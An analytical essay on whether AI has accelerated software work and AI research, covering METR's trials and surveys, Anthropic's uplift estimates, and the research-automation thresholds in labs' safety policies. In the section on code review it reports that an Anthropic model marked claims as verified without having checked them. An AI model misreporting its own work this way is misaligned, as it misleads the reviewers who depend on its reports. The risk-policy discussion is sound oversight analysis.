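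Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference on six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, which reduces the total from 40 hours to 28, or by 30%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no effect, however carefully METR analyses the data.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so a preference for working with AI wasn't the only reason developers stayed away. Among those who took part, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how many hours the agent's task had taken them.

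In February 2026, METR therefore announced that it was changing the design. It could pay more for shorter, more intense experiments, or give everybody the same fixed tasks so that nobody could hold any back. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. But the developers who rely on AI most would then be even less willing to join, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect. The original trial was convincing partly because people did their own work under nearly normal conditions, and each of these changes would give up some of that.

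The developers' refusal shows that they strongly prefer working with the tools, and people usually have reasons for such preferences. But the participants in the first trial also liked their tools, and they believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR also tried to ask better questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked one question about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and three about value. One value question was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

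The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people use AI for things that are quick to do with it but not very important.

In an extreme example from METR, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. To repeat that week without AI, she would need 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so she could honestly report that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth little, she has done roughly the 36 hours of useful work she would have done anyway, and the other four hours may even have been wasted.

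Anthropic's poll tried to avoid overestimates by asking only about projects that staff would have done without AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of their current tasks, and so overestimate. For example, a person who now builds three dashboards for each project may count them as part of the project.

Respondents estimated the value of AI at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. This trend relies on memories and forecasts, so it is less reliable than if METR had surveyed the same people each year, as it would like to do.

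METR lists several reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably when they should have been nearly the same, since someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work presumably got half of that work's value from AI. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

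METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They know the 2025 trial better than anyone, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that staff estimates depend partly on what staff have read about the accuracy of such estimates.

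The median respondent would also give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employees don't receive most of the value of their work. It does suggest that respondents aren't just telling the researchers what they want to hear.

METR's estimates of 1.5x to 13x time savings, based on its own staff's transcripts, should also be adjusted downward. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats them as a soft upper limit, and its author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Some of the highest savings may come from running several agents at once, which also made hours hard to count in the second experiment.

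### From code to releases and downloads

Researchers can track the work itself instead of asking people how fast they work. Anthropic reports that GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. At that rate, people and agents would make about 14 times as many changes in a year, but the amount of useful software has almost certainly not grown that much.

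A merged request is a better measure of output than a commit, because it is a complete change that somebody has accepted into the shared code. But a developer can merge twice as many requests by working twice as fast, by splitting the work into smaller pieces, or by making changes that weren't worth the effort before. METR's experiments avoided most of this problem by measuring how long people took to do tasks they had already chosen.

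Releases and downloads are closer than the amount of code to what users get. Suppose some open-source projects start to produce twice as much code but release only 25% more versions, and their downloads stay the same. These figures alone wouldn't be enough to show that most of the new code was useless.

Before releasing code, a project has to test the changes together, write documentation and decide what belongs in the next version. Some of the additional code may never have been meant for a release. Each release may also contain more than it used to, in which case the 25% understates the gain.

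Downloads depend on users as well as developers. People have limited time to try new software, so if every project releases 25% more versions and total downloads stay the same, each version gets 20% fewer. A release can also be better without attracting new users, for instance by fixing a bug that annoyed existing ones. A flat download total therefore doesn't prove that the additional work was worthless, but it doesn't support the idea that users are getting twice as much out of software because developers write twice as much code.

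### Review as a bottleneck

In most software teams, at least one person has to read a change before it becomes part of the product. AI can multiply the number of changes without adding people who understand the code well enough to judge them, which is why review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

A bottleneck like this can appear quite suddenly. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day. If changes arrive at random times and some take longer to read than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submitting a change to getting an answer:

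time in days = 1 / (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day).

With five changes a day, an answer takes a fifth of a day on average. With eight, it takes half a day, and with 9.5, it takes two days. Going from five to 9.5 not quite doubles the number of changes but makes the wait ten times as long. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing, and writing code faster no longer makes any difference.

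Anthropic's eightfold increase is in merged code, so review hasn't prevented it. Its staff must have reviewed code faster, shared the reviewing among more people, used AI to help, or checked less carefully. The count of merged lines would look the same in each case, although less careful checking would cause problems later.

Reading less carefully is risky with current models because their reports of their own work aren't always reliable. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview labelled claims as verified against the live system without having checked them, and gave three wrong answers in a row to one question. In another session, a user found four errors in a tutorial by Mythos Preview, asked twice for a fact-check, and still found mistakes. The company picked these cases to show the model's weaknesses, so they are no more typical than the two-hour diagnosis. But a reviewer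 doesn't know in advance whether a change came from a session like these or one like the diagnosis.

AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic reviewer checks every proposed change before it can be merged, and the company's test on past incidents suggests that it catches a worthwhile share of serious bugs. If people come to trust it for routine changes, they can focus on difficult ones, and the bottleneck will move again. Anthropic's staff already produce more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and faster code review won't help it choose among them.

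### From open-source projects to AI laboratories

METR's two experiments measured open-source developers. The gain should be larger at AI laboratories, because their staff use the newest models first, sometimes months before anyone else, and know how to get the most out of them. Laboratories can also change their working methods quickly, whereas a bank may take a year to let its engineers use an agent built at Anthropic.

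Laboratories can also benefit from their research without any downloads. If a researcher finds a better way to train a model, the laboratory can use it in the next training run without persuading any customers to adopt it. Users' limited attention therefore matters less inside a laboratory.

Other differences make it harder for the laboratories to turn additional code into progress. A research idea may need weeks on expensive chips before anybody knows whether it works, while an ordinary software team can usually test a change in minutes on cheap machines. Bugs can also be harder to notice. A website bug causes complaints the same day, but a subtle bug in a training run can produce a slightly worse model without anybody realising. Neither problem affects the developers in METR's trials very much.

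METR's percentages probably don't carry over to laboratories, which may gain more or less. The gap between the amount of code and the results is more likely to carry over, because laboratories also have to review, test and select work. At Anthropic, merged code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, while staff estimated in March that their output had risen about fourfold.

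Outsiders can study some of a laboratory's output directly. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 500 accounts contributed, and the analysis focused on 41 people with permission to change the code themselves. The data are public and record real work on a laboratory's product. But Codex is a program for using OpenAI's models, so changes to its code are weak evidence of how fast the company trains better models.

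The closest research equivalent to downloads would be something like the number of findings that a laboratory uses in its next model. A laboratory could randomly sample projects that began in the same month, including failures, and check a year later which had changed how it trains its models. It could then do the same for projects from before it had agents, adjusting for the chips it has bought since. Anthropic took a small, informal step in this direction when it followed up on its early success stories, and within a few weeks it found that people deserved some of the credit.

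## Has AI sped up AI progress as a whole?

Researchers can work faster without their laboratory's models improving any faster. The most important impact claim is that AI systems now improve faster because AI helps to build them. Testing whether progress has sped up requires a consistent measure of it over several years, and testing whether AI is the reason requires an estimate of how fast progress would be now without AI.

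In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", and that the main cause was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. "Drastically" could mean 1.5 times as fast or five times as fast.

Amodei sees data that outsiders don't, and he used the claim to argue for limits on his own company. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also be good advertising, and Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. His statement is a good reason to look for measurements, but it is not itself a measurement.

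OpenAI made a weaker claim that month. Its staff had the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, which would be true even if research went only 1.2 times as fast as before.

### Eight months of progress in two

The most striking measurement came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and so remains useful after models have mastered the older tests. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores had risen in a nearly straight line.

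*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay in a newsletter on AI forecasting, reports Anthropic's estimates of how much steeper the line had become. They depend on where the line bends:

| Model at which the trend bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The essay's title comes from the 4.28 figure. At that rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview contained about 8.6 months of progress. The essay also estimates the two models' scores from Anthropic's graph, at about 153 and 161. A gain of eight points used to take roughly six months, so the jump was large by either method.

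The 4.28 depends almost entirely on two models, so a small shift in announcement dates would change it a lot. Eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced within nine days of Mythos Preview, scored about where the old trend predicted. The essay describes Mythos Preview as a likely outlier. Its size may be one reason, since leaked information suggests it belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. But his estimate of the computation used, about 10^27 operations, roughly matches the industry's long-term trend.

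The jump was the most dramatic evidence of faster progress that spring, but Anthropic didn't credit it to AI. It interviewed the people who had made the advances and described the gains it could identify as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

Outsiders can't check these interviews because the research details are secret, though Anthropic gave external reviewers some more information. The interviews could also miss indirect help. Suppose a researcher had an important idea during a week when Claude was repairing her training run. She could truthfully say that the idea was hers, even if she would otherwise have spent the week on the repair.

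### What counts as a doubling

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its overall progress. It concluded, in a passage that Kwa quotes, that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling."

This is a demanding test. A jump isn't sustained if the next models return to the old trend, and a doubling isn't attributable to AI if it comes from buying chips or hiring people.

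Anthropic used its index to judge the pace of progress, and interviews and a staff poll to judge AI's contribution. In the poll, staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes passages of the card in which Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace, because promising ideas also need computing power for tests at scale. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. Greenblatt calculated from the same fourfold figure that progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to double.

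The two calculations make very different assumptions about how much progress depends on researchers' output. If doubling progress takes an uplift of 40 and the relationship has a constant exponent, Anthropic's labour exponent is about 0.19. Greenblatt's is 0.55, but he applies it only to the two thirds of progress he credits to better algorithms. An uplift of 4 therefore gives ⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓, or about 1.8. The table applies both approaches to the fourfold estimate and to a later poll, in which staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their gain at around 12x on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

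| Staff's estimate of their own uplift | Overall speed-up implied by Anthropic's April figures | Overall speed-up by Greenblatt's method |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (March 2026) | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 12x (October 2026) | 1.6x | 2.9x |

The October answers imply much more than a doubling by Greenblatt's method (⅔ × 12^0.55 + ⅓ is about 2.9) but not by Anthropic's. They are also poor evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak, partly because staff put little effort into answering.

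Neither 1.3x nor 1.8x is a doubling, but both would matter. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index like Anthropic's, and would still do so without AI:

| AI's effect on the pace | Points gained per year | Time for 15 points | Extra points after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 months | 0 |
| 1.3x | 19.5 | 9.2 months | 9 |
| 1.8x | 27 | 6.7 months | 24 |
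| 2x | 30 | 6 months | 30 |

If AI sped up the laboratory's progress by 1.8x, the laboratory would make a year's worth of progress in less than seven months, and could still correctly report that AI had not doubled its pace. Such a report is therefore very little evidence that the effect is small.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Anyone who cited the card as evidence that AI had caused no acceleration would have misread it.

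### A higher level or a faster rate

Outside Anthropic, the trend looks steadier. The best score on Epoch's public index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, a fast rate that isn't noticeably increasing.

Ramez Naam argued in September that the level of AI capability had risen but the rate of improvement had not. Suppose models gain 15 points a year, and a new training method adds another 10 points once. The gain is 25 points that year and 15 again the next. If we measure the slope across the jump, progress seems to have become 1.67 times as fast, but this apparent acceleration disappears as later models come out. We need those later models to distinguish a single step from a faster trend, and in April there were hardly any.

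Naam also doubted the size of the Mythos Preview jump. He reportedly used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale, where it looked less impressive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* didn't verify the conversion, but noted that Naam's score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the public one.

Naam also argues from OpenAI's data on the tasks its researchers give to agents. He reads OpenAI's chart as an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning that agents would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. This figure and OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours can both be true of the same agents, although the first sounds much worse. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve that METR uses, 80% at 15 minutes and 46% at three hours correspond to a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

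An 80% horizon of 15 minutes is a good reason not to leave an agent alone with a day's work. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of research, because researchers can steer agents and fix their mistakes. OpenAI's data also end in July, around when Amodei says progress became drastically faster.

The public trend is also incomplete because it includes only models that outsiders can test. If companies start to withhold their best models for longer, their internal progress can speed up while the public trend stays the same. This is a practical problem now because Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

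One company's progress can also speed up while the industry's best score keeps rising at a steady rate. Suppose Anthropic's models were ten points behind the leader's and caught up within a year. If the best score rose by 15 points that year, Anthropic's would have risen by 25.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR could include models that the public trend leaves out. For its November assessment, it examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

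The data included models that finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7x, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it covers newer, unreleased models. As thezvi points out, the unreleased models don't fit the idea of a single step at Mythos Preview, although the public models alone could.

The new estimate is very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic got in April by placing the bend at Opus 4.5, although METR had many more months of data. The 4.28 that produced the "eight months in two" headline now seems to result from measuring from one model to the next. Naam's argument was reasonable given the public evidence, but it is probably wrong about Anthropic.

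It may still be right about the industry. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other laboratories' models. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR thinks the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier growth figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, the 1.9x exaggerates the acceleration.

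Other choices in the analysis give results from 1.1x to 2.9x. METR concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The index may overstate the improvement in real work because its tasks are easy to check. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, in which case part of the speed-up could be a return to normal.

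Readers have to trust METR more than they should need to, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. However, METR accepted no payment for the work, and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

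Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before, though how much faster is very uncertain. The evidence for the whole industry is much weaker.

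### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can speed up because a laboratory has hired more people or bought more chips. It can also stay steady while AI makes a large difference, if it would otherwise have slowed down. In the following invented cases, models used to gain 15 points a year before AI could help:

| What else changed | Points a year now without AI | Actual points a year now | Change in the trend | AI's effect |
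|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 27 | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| The laboratory bought many more chips | 24 | 27 | 1.8x | 1.1x |
| Improvements became much harder to find | 10 | 15 | None | 1.5x |
| Improvements became somewhat harder to find | 12 | 24 | 1.6x | 2x |

If a laboratory's progress holds steady at 15 points a year but would have slowed to ten without AI, AI has added five points a year even though the trend hasn't changed. If progress rises to 27 points a year but the laboratory had bought enough chips to reach 24 anyway, AI accounts for only three of those points. The case with a rise from 15 to 24 is hard to judge by a doubling test, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI but not twice as fast as before.

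METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Steady growth couldn't explain the change either, because Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025. Additional staff, chips for experiments and people's own ideas may still have contributed.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's finding that people, not AI, were responsible for the Mythos Preview advances.

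Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI's effect is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7x. If AI already made research 1.1 times as fast in the earlier period, its full effect is about 1.8x. For the increase in AI's help to double the pace by itself, with the same 80% share, the total pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one.

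METR's central estimates fall somewhat short of a doubling attributable to AI, though its range of uncertainty includes one. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work. After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", thezvi reports. She may be right, but the published figures don't establish it.

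Industry totals have an additional problem, because their growth can accelerate even if no company's does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, without Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. For example, if one company's revenue starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

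### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can make research faster without causing self-reinforcing acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues found in September that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

AI can speed up research considerably even while progress slows down. Suppose each generation of models makes research 30% faster, but the next generation takes 50% more work because the easy improvements are gone. Each generation then takes about 15% longer than the one before (1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15). Without AI's growing help, it would take 50% longer. If each generation instead made research 50% faster and the work grew by only 30%, each would take about 13% less time than the last.

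METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even if there is no major bottleneck, progress could continue without accelerating if improvements become harder to find about as fast as AI becomes more helpful.

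Research can go much faster with AI's help while people still direct it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up R&D before fully automating it. Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to soon. This is consistent with his September statement that AI was the main cause of faster progress.

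### Which statements conflict

Several claims appear to disagree because they answer different questions. OpenAI's statement that agents accelerate research is about people working with agents, while Naam's 15-minute figure is about agents finishing tasks reliably. Anthropic credited people with an advance it had made by April, while Amodei was describing the period since the summer. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Amodei only if he meant that the acceleration would already sustain itself.

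Amodei's "drastically faster" and the Opus 5.5 system card's finding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress came from the same company in the same month, but they give very different impressions. Both could be true if AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A reader would probably imagine a larger speedup from the essay alone and a smaller one from the finding alone.

Anthropic and METR seem to disagree about how much AI development accelerated inside the company over the summer. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave sensitive details out of the public report, but METR concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

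Amodei's claim about the whole industry also conflicts with Naam's, at least for the period they both cover. Epoch's steady public trend supports Naam's claim, but a few months of released models aren't enough to establish what has happened inside the companies since the summer. METR's figure of 1.4x for models from all developers falls between the two claims.

Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much more productive researchers must become before overall progress doubles. It matters a great deal whether the answer is closer to five times or 40.

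Anthropic could collect some evidence on AI's contribution to AI progress as it introduces new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also adopted a voluntary rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If Anthropic instead gave the model to different research teams at randomly chosen times, it could compare the progress of teams that had the model with that of teams that didn't yet have it.

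Fourteen days is probably too short for most research results to appear, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends might be enough. The comparison would still be difficult, because teams without the model might switch to other projects. OpenAI's computing power shifted to other models in a similar way in August, after the company restricted work on its Astra model. The chips allocated to training experiments with models of Astra's class fell by a further 59% in a week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

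## Do safety thresholds ask for the same thing their evidence measures?

Anthropic's doubling test comes from its safety policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Each company names levels of AI research automation that call for stronger safeguards, such as better protection against model theft. To decide whether a model has reached a level, a company needs evidence about whatever the level describes. In February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for the pace of AI progress, but its risk assessment relied mainly on a survey about whether Claude could replace a junior researcher.

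### Replacing researchers, assisting them and speeding up progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its changes since 2023. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. OpenAI announced version 2 of its policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, with no listed change to its two levels for AI research since version 3.0.

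| Policy | What AI has to do | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1 (31 March 2025), lower level | "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | Capability: replace junior researchers |
| Anthropic 2.1, higher level | Cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Impact: speed up progress |
| Anthropic 3.0 (24 February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Capability to have an impact: 2x |
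| Anthropic 3.1 (2 April 2026) | "fully substitute" for all research staff, or double the pace expected without AI | Capability, or an impact of 2x |
| Anthropic 3.4 (8 July 2026) | The same, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Capability, or an impact of 2x by both comparisons |
| OpenAI 2 (15 April 2025), High | Help as much as an assistant for every researcher would | Impact: assist researchers |
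| OpenAI 2, Critical (one way to reach it) | Make progress five times as fast for several months | Impact: 5x |
| Google 3.1 (17 April 2026), acceleration | Lead to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Adoption and impact, with no stated factor |
| Google 3.1, automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Capability: replace research teams |

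A model has to be affordable as well as capable to reach a replacement level. Anthropic's level includes a model that could substitute for its research staff at up to five times what the staff cost, while Google's requires roughly comparable costs. If AI could do the work of a $1 billion research staff for $4 billion, it would meet Anthropic's cost condition but presumably not Google's.

The High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is harder to check because OpenAI would have to estimate how much its researchers would get done without the model and how much they would get done if each had an assistant instead. A model could reach this level without being able to do anyone's whole job.

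The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold speed-up comes too late as a warning, because about three years of progress could accumulate first. That figure is about right, since seven months at five times the normal pace equals 35 months of normal progress. The post also says that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" or "several months", and that its GPT-5.5 system card lists no external evaluators for self-improvement.

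The post proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. This rule would be more definite, but it would replace a measure of impact with a measure of capability. Two months of work is also more than 300 hours, about 20 times the length above which METR called its measurements unreliable.

### Twice as fast as what?

Some readers thought version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could refer to a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that the policy meant a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

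Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9x. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81x. If AI helped only with algorithms and computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress, so work on algorithms would have to go three times as fast to double the overall pace.

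The choice of baseline can decide whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold. In the earlier hypothetical example, the laboratory's models went from gaining 15 points a year to 24, but would have gained only 12 without AI. The laboratory meets the condition in Anthropic's April version but falls short of the July version, which also requires double the old pace, or 30 points a year. Google might count the rise from 15 to 24 as a substantial acceleration.

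Anthropic said it made the July change because the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same pace. The reason is sensible, but the change also means that AI could become responsible for half of a laboratory's progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also made the threshold stricter in July by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" there.

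### The Risk Report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several dangers, including the danger that AI could automate research and cause sudden shifts in the balance of power. The report's argument about this danger has three steps. First, Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not fully automate AI R&D and was not very close to doing so. Second, Anthropic understands AI R&D better than other fields and uses it as an early proxy for them. Third, the lack of full automation is enough to consider the risk low for now. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low".

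Anthropic's tests could no longer give much support to the first step. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another, it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but the tests' designer had chosen that limit by judgment. Opus 4.6 still solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems, but that is weak evidence about its ability to do research.

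Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The threshold was a probability above 50%, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it. Staff said the model couldn't manage its own work on ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

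This question matches the lower level in the 2025 policy, which was still in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 earlier that month. By the time of the Risk Report, the new threshold was two years of progress in one. The evidence and the threshold therefore concerned different things:

| Part of the assessment | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| Threshold in version 3.0 | Whether a model could double the pace of AI progress |
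| Main claim in the Risk Report | Whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate AI R&D |
| Main survey question | Whether it could soon replace an entry-level researcher |

The survey supports the claim about full automation fairly directly, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff either. To draw a conclusion about the pace of progress, one must also assume that AI will be able to replace junior researchers before it doubles that pace. The 2025 policy fits that order, with replacement as the lower level and acceleration as the higher one. But the order isn't guaranteed, because a tool can make every researcher faster without being able to replace a junior researcher.

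Anthropic also had one piece of evidence about the pace of progress. It compared successive models, for instance by estimating how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Its best estimate was that exponential progress had been relatively steady over the previous year. This evidence came closest to measuring what the new threshold covers, but Anthropic called the work early-stage and had low confidence in the result.

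### METR's review

In May, METR published an outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It sorted its objections by severity and considered several of them significant.

One significant problem was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have put the chance at 45%, and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 45% chance would be a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

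METR also doubted that staff could answer well even with better answer options, because its own trial had found that developers were badly wrong about how AI affected their speed. It was especially sceptical of guesses by people who had spent little time with a model about how much better that model might become with improved tools.

METR rated the sample size a minor issue. If one in ten Anthropic researchers believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. But a larger sample wouldn't help much if most people misjudge the model in the same direction.

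The survey's framing was another minor issue, because a respondent could easily tell which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is its term for a set of safeguards) and told staff that it was a main input for ruling ASL 4 in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

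Five of the 16 had first chosen an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If it had also questioned the other 11, some of them might have changed their minds in the opposite direction.

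One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. Reporting that "a third of Anthropic's staff think Claude can replace a researcher" would be just as misleading, because the question was about the next three months and some of the five had apparently misunderstood it.

METR's most important objection was that even perfect evidence against full automation would not rule out a dramatic acceleration. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still choose the overall direction. Suppose those activities used to take 80% of researchers' time and now take none. The researchers could work five times as fast, and by Greenblatt's method AI progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a doubling, even though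 the laboratory would still need people to direct the research.

METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other sciences. It thought Anthropic was probably right to do so, though METR had not examined the question deeply.

METR's agreement with the conclusion depended on additional evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field. This is also better evidence about replacement than about speed, because the public might not have known if Opus 4.6 had sped up research inside Anthropic. METR did see some private material, including scores on the capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes, but found this material meaningful rather than sufficient by itself.

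### What Anthropic changed

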